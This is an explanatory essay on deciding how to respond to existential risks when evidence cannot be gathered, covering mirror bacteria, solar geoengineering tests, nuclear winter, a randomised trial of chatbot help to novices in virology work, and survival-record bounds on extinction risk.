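# The knowledge gap in existential risk: how to decide when the evidence cannot be gathered

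## What is a knowledge gap, and why is it so wide for existential risks?

An existential risk is a possibility of human extinction or of some comparably final loss. The usual examples are a large asteroid, a supervolcano, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and scientific bodies sometimes have to decide how to respond to such a risk with much less evidence than they would accept elsewhere. A regulator deciding whether to license a new drug can order a trial in which some patients take the drug and others do not, then count who recovered and who fell ill. A committee judging a possible extinction event cannot order a trial, because nobody can expose one part of the planet to the event and keep the rest as a control group. If the committee's estimate is wrong, there might also be no one left to correct it.

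The philosopher Christian Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, calls the committee's predicament a knowledge gap, meaning that someone has to make a decision without knowing facts that are relevant to it. He adapted the term from "evidence gaps" and "research gaps" in health technology assessment, the field that reviews the evidence for medical treatments. A gap can include imprecise figures, questions that people know they cannot answer, and questions that nobody has thought to ask.

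Every real decision involves some knowledge gap, so finding one does not settle what to do. Munthe (2017), in *Precaution and Ethics*, a report for the Swiss federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, says the decision-maker can tolerate the gap and decide anyway, or put the decision off and try to narrow the gap. If she puts it off, she also has to decide how much time, effort and money to spend on doing so. His example of putting a decision off is the moratorium linked with the 1975 Asilomar conference, when the technique of recombining DNA from different organisms was new. Scientists themselves held back live applications while they learned more about how the technique worked and how it might behave outside a laboratory. Knowing when to end a moratorium is harder than calling one, because human knowledge is always imperfect and there is always some reason to investigate further.

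How wide a knowledge gap is depends on the standard the decision-maker applies. Suppose engineers estimate that the failure of a planned dam would kill between 200 and 400 people. If the planning rule forbids any dam whose failure might kill more than 1,000, the estimate is all the planners need. If they must instead choose the site where a failure would kill the fewest people, and the figure for the rival site is 300, the same estimate is not precise enough. Munthe makes this point with ranges of life expectancy and numbers of deaths, arguing that a well-supported range is sufficient knowledge for a criterion framed in ranges but leaves a gap when the criterion requires an exact number.

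Choosing a standard that requires very little information does not solve the problem, because a usable standard has to compare greater risks with smaller ones, and that requires the missing facts. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that nobody may ever risk the extermination of humanity. Under that rule, a bare possibility of extermination is enough to forbid an option, whatever the probability. Munthe objects that every option, including doing nothing, carries some possibility of extermination, so the rule would forbid them all.

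### Expected value, credence and unknown odds

The most familiar standard for comparing risks is expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Munthe compares two lotteries, one with an even chance of winning or losing €1 and the other with an even chance of winning or losing €10,000. Both have an expected value of zero, yet most people would regard them as very different bets. Munthe takes this as a sign that the size of a possible harm may deserve more weight than the expected value formula gives it.

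The expected-value formula needs a probability for every outcome. If a hypothetical technology has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is eight. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected number is eight million. When experts cannot say where between those two probabilities the truth lies, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from eight to eight million, and calculating it does not help with a decision that depends on it.

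People can hold a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability, even when they have no frequencies to count. The philosopher of science Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, gives an example of where credences come from. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 would bet on 9. But 11 fits equally well if the numbers are the odd primes with 1 put in front, and so does 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2645. The confidence in 9 comes from expectations people had before they saw the sequence, which statisticians call priors. A longer sequence would correct a bad prior. For an unprecedented catastrophe there may be no observations to correct it, so two careful people can hold credences that differ by a factor of a thousand, with neither able to point to a mistake the other has made.

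According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, as at a roulette table. They call it "under uncertainty" when the probabilities are unavailable or only partly available, as when a forecaster can only say that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. People very rarely know a probability with certainty, so most decisions outside a casino lean towards uncertainty. Being unaware of the possibilities themselves is worse than not knowing their odds. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. People can't control which possibilities they are aware of at a given time. In 1900, nobody could have assigned a probability to nuclear war, because nobody had the idea of a nuclear weapon.

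### Munthe's wider sense of "existential risk"

Munthe uses "existential risk" to mean a knowledge gap that includes a bare possibility or a vague likelihood of ultimate harm. This differs from a risk in the technical sense, which pairs a precise probability with a precise outcome. He takes the term "ultimate harm" from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. It covers any scenario in which everything of value, or almost everything, disappears.

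Munthe's definition is wider than the usual one. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom and define an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Munthe's definition works with any theory of what is good. Someone who values ecosystems for their own sake could count the death of nearly all wild nature as ultimate harm even if people survived it in sealed cities. Munthe's lecture slides, *The Price of Precaution*, also list views on which the end of humanity need not be so bad: human life may be less valuable than people suppose, as the philosopher David Benatar argues, or machines with equally valuable qualities might peacefully take our place.

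*Democratising Risk*, a chapter critical of the field, objects that any definition in terms of lost value ties the subject to one group's values. It proposes studying extinction separately from the question of how bad extinction would be. Munthe makes the dependence on values explicit but does not remove it, so two people could agree on every fact about a scenario and still disagree about whether it is an existential risk. Evidence is about equally scarce under either definition, so human extinction can serve as the central case.

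Munthe's usage also has an odd consequence. If astronomers worked out the exact odds and effects of an asteroid strike, it would no longer be an existential risk in his sense, though it would be just as deadly and most writers would still call it one. But his definition fits the threats people actually worry about, which are poorly understood. A definition that treated their probability as known would leave out what makes it hard to decide how to respond to them.

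Following the mathematician Olle Häggström, Munthe distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. Some threats, such as a large meteorite, exist whatever people do. Decision-makers then have to decide how much to spend on a defence without knowing how well it would work. Other threats arise from human action that is otherwise useful, as when a beneficial product of biotechnology or nanotechnology spreads out of control in nature. In these cases, they have to decide how much to spend on investigating the danger before deciding whether to use the technology at all. If the technology had no benefits, a small suspicion of danger would be reason enough to leave it alone without further research.

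Waiting affects the two kinds of risk differently. When a laboratory postpones a risky release, it also postpones the danger, but it forgoes whatever good the product would have done. Waiting does not delay a meteorite strike. The line between the two kinds is not entirely firm, however. Currie notes that the size of a "natural" risk depends partly on what people have done to understand and reduce it. Munthe's slides include the case in which a suspect technology, such as geoengineering or space technology, also protects against some other disaster, so holding it back creates a risk too.

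### How institutions close ordinary gaps

Courts and regulators routinely make decisions despite knowledge gaps. A criminal court applies a standard of proof. If the prosecution fails to meet it, the court acquits and the case ends, even if nobody in the courtroom knows who committed the crime. A drug regulator specifies in advance which types of study a company must submit. It decides once it has those studies, although another trial with more patients would nearly always add information.

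Munthe thinks such rules are defensible even though they are somewhat arbitrary, because at some point reaching a decision matters more than being surer of it. A routine that settles the matter somewhere near that point is good enough, without proof that it was exactly the right place to stop. In the Swiss report he adds that one should judge a regulatory system as a whole, since even a good system will handle some individual cases badly, and a reasonable society accepts this for the sake of the general result.

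Even for ordinary dangers, routine risk assessments leave some gaps open, and those may be the ones that turn out to matter. Munthe observes that licensing authorities miss the risks of releasing pharmaceuticals into the environment because they examine drugs one at a time. Antibiotics released this way can drive the spread of resistant bacteria.

The justification for deciding on incomplete evidence fails for ultimate harm, such as extinction. A regulator can withdraw a drug that turns out to injure people and tighten the rules for the next one, but extinction leaves no next case, so a good record elsewhere cannot make up for the mistake. Munthe argues that when the loss would be total, it is hard to maintain that reaching a decision matters more than making sure. No amount of investigation then looks like enough, a difficulty he calls the black hole challenge.

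When lawmakers cannot get proof, they often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before the harm is proven. In Munthe's formulation, society has reason to prevent an activity that may do great harm unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious.

### Why the facts are missing

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of a precedent. Scientists usually need several instances of an event to model it. Geologists can use traces in rocks to reconstruct how often asteroid impacts and large eruptions happen and how they affect the climate. Currie adds that our species has lasted some hundred thousand years without a natural event wiping it out, which gives at least a provisional reason to expect the same of the next hundred years. The reason is provisional partly because only a species that survived could look back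 at its record. New human-made dangers have no such record, and Bostrom, in a passage that Currie quotes, describes them as "threats we have no track record of surviving". Extreme climate change is an example. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the philosopher John Halstead's observation that warming of more than six degrees would take temperatures far outside anything that *Homo sapiens* or its immediate ancestors have experienced.

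Complexity widens the gap, because the damage from a catastrophe depends on how many systems fail together. Currie and the philosopher Kirsten Walsh call a system "wild" when it is high in both interference and noise. Interference is high when the parts depend on each other so closely that an investigator cannot tell what any one of them does alone. Noise is high when outside shocks keep disturbing the whole system. Currie's example is an extreme solar flare, which he says would kill the roughly half a million people in the air at any moment, disable all satellites and temporarily strip away the ozone layer. Beyond these direct effects, it is much harder to predict how trade, transport, health services and governments would fail and how each failure would aggravate the others. Those failures would determine whether the flare caused a terrible year or the collapse of civilisation. Scientists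 normally study a system by isolating its components and testing them separately. Nobody can do this with the world economy, and some tests on wild systems would create the danger they were meant to measure.

Many outcomes also depend on what people choose to do. Munthe's report discusses genetically modified crops that tolerate a herbicide. Farmers may breed resistant weeds if the market leads them to grow the same crop and spray the same chemical over large areas year after year, and no greenhouse study of the plant would reveal this. People also react to risk assessments. Publishing an asteroid's orbit does not change its course, but a government that reads an alarming estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war may change its alert procedures, making the estimate out of date. Currie worries about the effect on researchers' standing. Officials may act rashly on an early, shaky result,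 or the public may stop listening after a series of warnings comes to nothing, although it is hard to tell a wrong warning from a right one when the event is very improbable.

The gap is also wide for technologies that do not yet exist. Munthe points out that people understand a technology better through research and documented experience of its use, and nobody has used these technologies yet. Synthetic biology is his clearest case. If biologists eventually build organisms from scratch, there will be no parent species from which to predict their behaviour. Artificial intelligence presents the same difficulty to some extent, since researchers can test existing systems but must extrapolate to the more capable ones that worry them. Waiting for experience would supply the evidence only after the technology was in use.

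Some of the missing facts are known but kept secret. An outside analyst estimating the chance of accidental nuclear war would want to know how often warning systems have failed and how the officers on duty responded, but can see only what governments choose to release. In biology, there can be good reasons for secrecy. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the problem of "dual-use" research, which has a beneficial purpose but could be used to cause harm. A full account of how a pathogen might become more contagious would help both analysts assessing the risk of a pandemic and anyone trying to start one.

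### What scientists have reason to study

Currie argues that the organisation of science makes the shortage worse than it has to be. He distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers work methodically through possibilities close to what they already believe, from "hot" searches, in which they jump to distant ones. For more than a century, for example, palaeontologists sorted dinosaurs into a bird-hipped and a lizard-hipped branch and fitted each new fossil from the base of the tree into one or the other. In 2017 Matthew Baron and colleagues published an analysis that drew the main division elsewhere. Their critics could restore the old tree only with very weak statistical support, and hypotheses that hardly anyone would have pursued before became worth pursuing.

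Currie thinks modern science mostly rewards the cold kind. He builds on the philosopher Kyle Stanford's comparison of science before the nineteenth century with science now. Researchers today depend on their peers' approval for money and posts, and funders want to see goals and likely results in advance. The head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the careers of everyone who works there. Young scientists are also poorly placed to take risks. Currie quotes a *Nature* editorial's estimate that only three or four in every hundred doctoral students in the United Kingdom will get a permanent university post. Work that crosses disciplines, as nearly all work on existential risk must, tends to end up in less prestigious journals. And a scientist who raises a safety concern about her own field may damage it, since funding and new recruits can leave quickly once a technology gets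 a bad reputation.

Existential risk lacks what Currie calls a "well-adapted" science. A scientific community is well adapted to the extent that its incentives promote the results people want from it, given the obstacles to knowledge in its field. Currie assumes that scientists generally adapt to whatever incentives they find. He objects that nobody has fitted those incentives to the study of existential risk, which calls for speculation, borrowed methods and a tolerance for being wrong.

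Currie's argument is informal, and he calls his list of causes speculative and surely incomplete. He also wrote it while working at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which would presumably benefit if funders took his advice. He concedes that cautious individuals can form an adventurous community if they start from sufficiently different places. Cold searching can also help with some existential risks. Astronomers have found most of the largest asteroids that pass near the Earth by surveying the sky methodically for years, but they knew what they were looking for and where to point the telescope. Currie's case is much stronger for dangers that have no precedent, and strongest for those that nobody has yet thought of, because a methodical search for them has no known answer to start from.

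## Can experiments supply the missing evidence?

For some existential risks, an experiment would create the danger it was meant to study. For others, a trial small enough to be safe is too small to show what would happen at full scale. Some events can't be staged at any size, so researchers have to study something similar, such as smoke from a forest fire instead of smoke from a burning city.

### When the experiment would create the danger

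Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all of these molecules reversed. Evolution works in small steps, so it could not make all of these changes at once, but a laboratory might eventually build such a cell.

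In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*). Some of the 38 had long hoped to make such an organism. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

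They argued that immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both detect bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape much of what normally kills bacteria, both inside a body and outside it. If it could also find enough to eat, it might spread like an invasive species with few predators. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought even a mirror bacterium that infected far fewer species could do irreversible damage.

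The experimental support for this comes from exposing immune systems to single mirror-image proteins. The proteins resisted the cutting-up that normally comes before an immune response, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Nobody has observed a whole mirror cell in a body or in soil, because none exists. Somebody would first have to make one, and Adamala and colleagues did not trust any method of containing it. Biologists can make a microbe depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error can undo this safeguard, and accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. A successful experiment would also show other people that a mirror cell can be made, and they might leave out the safeguards.

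Many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so a sceptic can object that it would starve. The paper concedes the disadvantage but points out that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough in many environments to support ordinary bacteria. Results for a single protein also may not hold for a living cell, which might provoke an immune response in ways that the protein does not. Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

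People also disagree about how soon a mirror organism could be made. The *Science* paper put the capability at least a decade away, and two of its authors later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. In *The story of mirror life* (2025), the estimates run from 10 to 50 years. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38, says there that it is probably some way off, but adds, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" The further off the organism is, the weaker the case for restricting neighbouring research now. The *Science* paper proposes no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, but it would bar anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. A lot of chemistry lies between the two, and restricting it too early would prevent useful work.

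Since publication, the scientists behind the warning have written essays, convened panels and helped to found a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that many participants in a US National Science Foundation meeting on the subject had reversed their position within five years. Their change of mind deserves some weight, because they were giving up a project they cared about. But they changed their minds because they reviewed what was already known about immunity and ecology and found it less reassuring than they had expected, not because of a new experiment on a mirror organism. A better argument could therefore still change their minds back.

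The paper's rule looks hard to satisfy because it requires compelling evidence of safety but forbids the one experiment that would supply it directly. Indirect evidence could still count. Researchers can study how mirror molecules interact with immune systems without building a cell, and a strong immune response would weaken the case for alarm. The rule is easier to accept because Adamala and colleagues found few benefits in mirror bacteria that chemists could not get by other means. McCarty and Moorhouse conclude in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the risks are uncertain and that "it is best not to find out".

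### When a small test does not show the full-scale effect

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most widely studied version, aircraft or balloons would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it forms fine reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in the same way. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world was about half a degree cooler for a few years.

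Releasing a few kilograms of the gas would harm nobody, but it would also reveal very little about releasing millions of tonnes. In a passage in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, the philosopher Martin Bunzl says that nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere". In his view, researchers therefore have to go straight from a computer model to the whole planet.

A brief release into clean air cannot show how large the particles would become after years of spraying. They start out small, but if the spraying continues, they collide and merge into larger ones, which reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out of the stratosphere sooner. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing for policymakers, explains that the first tonne of gas therefore cools the Earth more than the last. Models also give different results. In five of them,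 the same 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year reduced the energy the Earth absorbs by anywhere from 0.8 to 2 watts per square metre.

Weather hides the effects of small releases as well. RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, pointed to the eruptions of Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009, which released 1.5 million and 1 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Instruments detected the clouds, but nobody could detect any effect on the climate. The Royal Society briefing cites a calculation that a three-month experiment in the tropics would need three times the effect of Pinatubo before satellites could confidently detect the change in the Earth's energy balance. Local effects are even harder to detect. The briefing shows four simulations of temperatures in Beijing with the same greenhouse gases and geoengineering, differing only in natural variability. Over ten-year periods,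 some show warming where others show cooling.

If only a very large release can produce a measurable result, running the test means carrying out the intervention it was supposed to evaluate. Such a test would also be hard to stop once companies had an interest in continuing it, according to the RealClimate post. The Royal Society said that after a sudden stop, the climate would return to nearly its untreated state within one or two decades, and that many ecosystems could not adapt to such rapid warming if the cooling had been substantial.

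MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, tried to quantify the claim that only full deployment would be informative. They proposed switching the cooling on and off at known times and looking for temperature changes that follow the same schedule. Ordinary weather does not follow the schedule, so it tends to average out. They tested how well this could work with twelve 500-year climate model simulations, dimming the sun in cycles of 2 to 64 years.

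They found that a useful test could be much smaller than full deployment. A ten-year cooling trial with about a tenth of the force of a doubling of carbon dioxide could set an upper limit on how strongly the climate responds over the first several decades. Researchers could be 90% confident that the true response to a doubling was no more than 1.5°C above their estimate. That limit is loose, given that the response in the model itself is 2.2°C. Estimating the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with a considerably stronger intervention. Whether a loose limit would justify ten years of deliberate cooling depends on what a decision-maker could do with it.

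A short trial would also end before slow effects, such as changes in ocean circulation, could appear. It would exaggerate the effect on rainfall, because land cools faster than the sea and the temperature difference between them helps drive the monsoon. Over India, the change in rainfall for each degree of cooling was about six times larger in the 2-year cycle than in the 64-year one. A government that relied on a short trial, or on the aftermath of a volcanic eruption, could greatly overestimate how much permanent geoengineering would change Indian rainfall.

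This reply addresses the problem of weather better than the problem of particles. MacMynowski and colleagues dimmed the sun directly in their model, so their simulations contained no particles that could grow, and they treated particle growth as a separate problem. Their confidence in a test of climate models also comes from a climate model, although its natural variability at the scales they studied was close to that of the real climate. They wrote that a test large enough to measure "could accurately be described as sub-scale deployment". Both sides therefore accept that a harmless release cannot reveal the climate's response and that a measurable one would affect the whole planet. They disagree about whether there is a stage in between at which people could learn something and still turn back.

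The outdoor trials under discussion today are far from that stage. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, defines small experiments as those releasing between one kilogram and one tonne of material, and intermediate ones as those releasing up to 1,000 tonnes. Model estimates of the sulphur dioxide needed to cool the world by 1°C range from 8 to 16 million tonnes a year, at least 8,000 times the largest of those releases. Small trials can still show how particles form and spread in their first hours, which would improve the models. In *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026) object to sorting trials simply into small and large, and distinguish near, intermediate and distant phases by aims as well as size.

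Even harmless trials have met resistance. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that researchers have completed only two outdoor aerosol releases since 2008, one in Russia and one in the UK, and that universities cancelled others in the UK and Sweden after local groups and campaigners objected. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is nevertheless funding five small outdoor experiments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* quotes the agency's condition that outdoor work must address essential questions that models cannot answer.

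People who agree that the full effect of solar geoengineering can't be tested still draw opposite conclusions. In a May 2026 working paper, the United Nations Environment Programme stressed how little small outdoor experiments can reveal, then called for more research. In a response titled *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, the campaigner Church (2026) argues that the same facts should lead governments to rule the technology out. Her conclusion holds only if a world without geoengineering is safer, and no field trial can establish that either, because it depends on how bad unchecked warming would be.

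### When researchers can study only a stand-in

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes smoke out of the lower air, and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues set it out in 1983. For a nuclear winter to occur, the explosions would have to start large fires, the fires would have to produce a great deal of soot, the soot would have to rise high enough and stay there, and the resulting cold would have to destroy crops over a wide area. Scientists can't burn a city to test the hypothesis, so they have looked for other events that resemble individual steps.

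The Kuwait oil fires were only a partial test of the nuclear winter hypothesis. In early 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, which burned for months. Sagan, a leading advocate of the hypothesis, had warned that smoke from such fires might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke did darken the sky and cool the ground beneath it, but most of it stayed in the lowest few kilometres, where rain and settling removed it fairly quickly. The world did not cool noticeably. The fires showed that a huge amount of black smoke does not necessarily reach the stratosphere, and that Sagan could be wrong about smoke. They did not refute nuclear winter, because the wells were separate fires scattered over a desert. A city burning all at once might draw in air from every side and send up a much stronger column of hot air.

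Forest fires later provided better evidence about height. In August 2017, large fires in British Columbia sent smoke up to about 12 kilometres. Sunlight warmed the soot, which warmed the surrounding air, and over the next two months the plume rose to about 23 kilometres. Satellites tracked it for more than eight months. Nuclear winter models had long relied on this self-lifting effect, which had now been observed in the real atmosphere. But the smoke disappeared faster than a standard model predicted, apparently because chemical reactions destroyed some of it. Only about 2% of the smoke was soot, or a few thousand tonnes. A commonly studied scenario, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, assumes five million tonnes.

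That figure is in dispute. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from such a war and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to have much effect on the climate. Researchers who had predicted severe cooling replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn. The two groups agree fairly well about what five million tonnes of soot would do in the stratosphere, but they disagree about how much flammable material a modern city contains and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm. The oil wells and the forests can't settle those questions because they don't resemble a city in these respects.

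In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the whole sequence, from the choice of targets to the effects on food and society. It found large uncertainties and missing data, and recommended further research, including more systematic comparison of models. Nuclear winter therefore remains a serious possibility, but nobody can say with much confidence how severe it would be. Some of the missing facts are unusually easy to get, however. For example, researchers can survey how much flammable material a city contains without setting a fire.

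### What a good experiment on one step can establish

When researchers can isolate one step and test it properly, they can learn a lot that argument alone would not have shown. One recent example concerns the worry that AI chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. For some years, the main evidence was that chatbots did well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts. Those results did not show whether chatbots would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this.

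The participants were 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample had come from.

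The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With only nine successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The true effect of the chatbots could plausibly be anywhere from cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

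The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that a chatbot would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, chatbots may make no difference to beginners or even hinder them, though the model put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison registered in advance, because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished. Other results also suggest a benefit, since participants with chatbots tended to get further through the steps, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so sooner.

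The trial showed a gap between how well chatbots answer questions about biology and how well they help a beginner do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. The gap matters because AI companies rely partly on written tests to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

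The figure of 2.62 describes only beginners, though, so it is not an upper limit on how much AI can add to the danger. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not have known enough to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. A trained biologist could do both, so she might gain much more from a chatbot, or she might gain much less because she needs less help. A trial without trained biologists cannot show which.

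The figure also reflects the models of mid-2025. On the task that required exact genetic sequences, the chatbots often gave wrong ones, but according to the paper, newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of the study. People will probably get better at using these tools, too. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

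The trial left out other steps in making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. These omissions made their work easier than a real attempt, while the eight-week limit and the older models made it harder. Because these errors work in opposite directions, nobody can correct for them just by raising or lowering the estimate.

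### From the trial to the catastrophe

One way to judge such an experiment is to write out the steps from the harmless trial to the catastrophe, find the ones the trial did not cover, and ask what supports the assumptions about them. The support is sometimes very good. Ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so we can conclude, without creating a mirror copy, that one could grow on them too, because the chemistry of the two would be identical in isolation. But this symmetry holds only while the bacterium is alone. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness to any body or ordinary microbe it met, so an experiment on ordinary bacteria does not show what would happen when they interact.

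For geoengineering, simulations give some reason to extrapolate from weak dimming of the sun to strong dimming, at least for temperature. MacMynowski and colleagues compared their weakest dimming with one four times as strong. Over more than two-thirds of the Earth's surface, the temperature change per unit of dimming agreed to within 25%. Rainfall responded less regularly, and the comparison gives no reason to extrapolate from ten years to a hundred. For particle colliders, physicists can point to cosmic rays, which have produced collisions of comparable energy throughout the Earth's history.

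An experiment's value also depends on which step it tests. A catastrophe needs every step on its path to work, so showing that one step fails rules out that path. If soot from burning cities could not reach the stratosphere, there would be no nuclear winter, however sensitive crops were to cold. Every version of the hypothesis depends on that step, which makes it a good one to study. The novice trial tested a step that an attacker might avoid. Even if it had proved that chatbots do not help beginners, a trained biologist could still carry out an attack. If a single step works, the path is still only possible. The Canadian smoke rose as the theory required, but a nuclear winter would need a thousand times more soot.

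When there is no better evidence for an untested step, people tend to rely on expert predictions. The biology trial gives a small indication of how reliable these are. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the central tasks. Their predictions were nearly twice the actual figure for the internet group and about five times the actual figure for the chatbot group.

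## Can the historical record supply it?

Humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and infectious diseases for at least 200,000 years, and none of these has wiped them out. That record is longer than any experiment could be, and it puts an upper limit on how dangerous natural hazards can be. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have a much shorter history, so the risk they pose is far more uncertain.

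### What survival shows about natural hazards

Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − r. The chance of surviving T years in a row is that number multiplied by itself T times, which for a small r comes very close to

P(surviving T years) = e^(−rT)

A species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 would have about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 14,000 the chance would be less than one in a million. *Homo sapiens* has lasted that long, so either the risk is lower than 1 in 14,000 or our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky.

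Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this reasoning to all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. A longer record gives a tighter bound. If the record starts with fossils from Morocco that are about 315,000 years old, the figures become 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000. If it covers the two million years of the genus *Homo*, the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

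These figures are upper limits. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century, which most people would find alarming. The record makes a higher risk unlikely, but it gives no reason to think the true risk is close to that limit. The 10% is the chance that a species facing that risk would have survived. Working out how probable the risk itself is also requires a prior. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect natural extinction could keep some of that belief after a 10% result, but hardly any after a one-in-a-million result.

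The risk need not have been constant, because the same calculation works for the average over the whole period. But applying the result to today requires assuming that natural risk is now no higher than that average, and counting the whole genus also requires assuming that earlier human species faced risks like ours.

Other evidence fits the bound. Estimates for mammals run up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, which gives a species roughly a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Frequent supervolcanic eruptions are also compatible with the bound. One estimate has eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happening every 17,000 years. At that rate our species has lived through about a dozen, so most can't have come close to killing everyone. The most severe eruption of the past two million years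 was at Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

The bound covers natural hazards only, because our ancestors survived without nuclear weapons or laboratories, and their survival is no evidence about either. Some risks combine natural and modern causes. Air travel can spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the bound still limits estimates of these risks to some extent. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound. *Extinction of the human species*, by ÓhÉigeartaigh, reports a caution from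 the risk researcher Seth Baum, who thinks the estimate neglects how old threats interact with the fragile systems that people now depend on. On the other hand, there are far more people now, and they live in more places.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 0.1% throughout, the chance of 81 years without one would be 0.999 to the power of 81, or about 0.92. At a yearly risk of 1%, it would be about 0.44. Neither figure makes the record surprising. The record is about twice as likely under the lower risk, so someone who found the two equally plausible in 1945 should now give the lower one about a two-in-three chance. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war would want to know which risk is right, but the record is only weak evidence for the lower one.

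The 81 years without a nuclear war do count against much higher risks. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of lasting that long would be under 2%. The 10% standard that gave the figure of 1 in 87,000 for natural extinction puts the ceiling for nuclear war at about 2.8% a year. Lowering that ceiling to 0.1% would take about 2,300 years without a nuclear war.

An average over 81 years is also a poor guide to next year's risk, because the risk has varied so much. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, that one crisis carried as much risk as 40 to 69 years at 1% a year. In that case, next year's risk depends mostly on whether another such crisis occurs, which we can't learn from the average.

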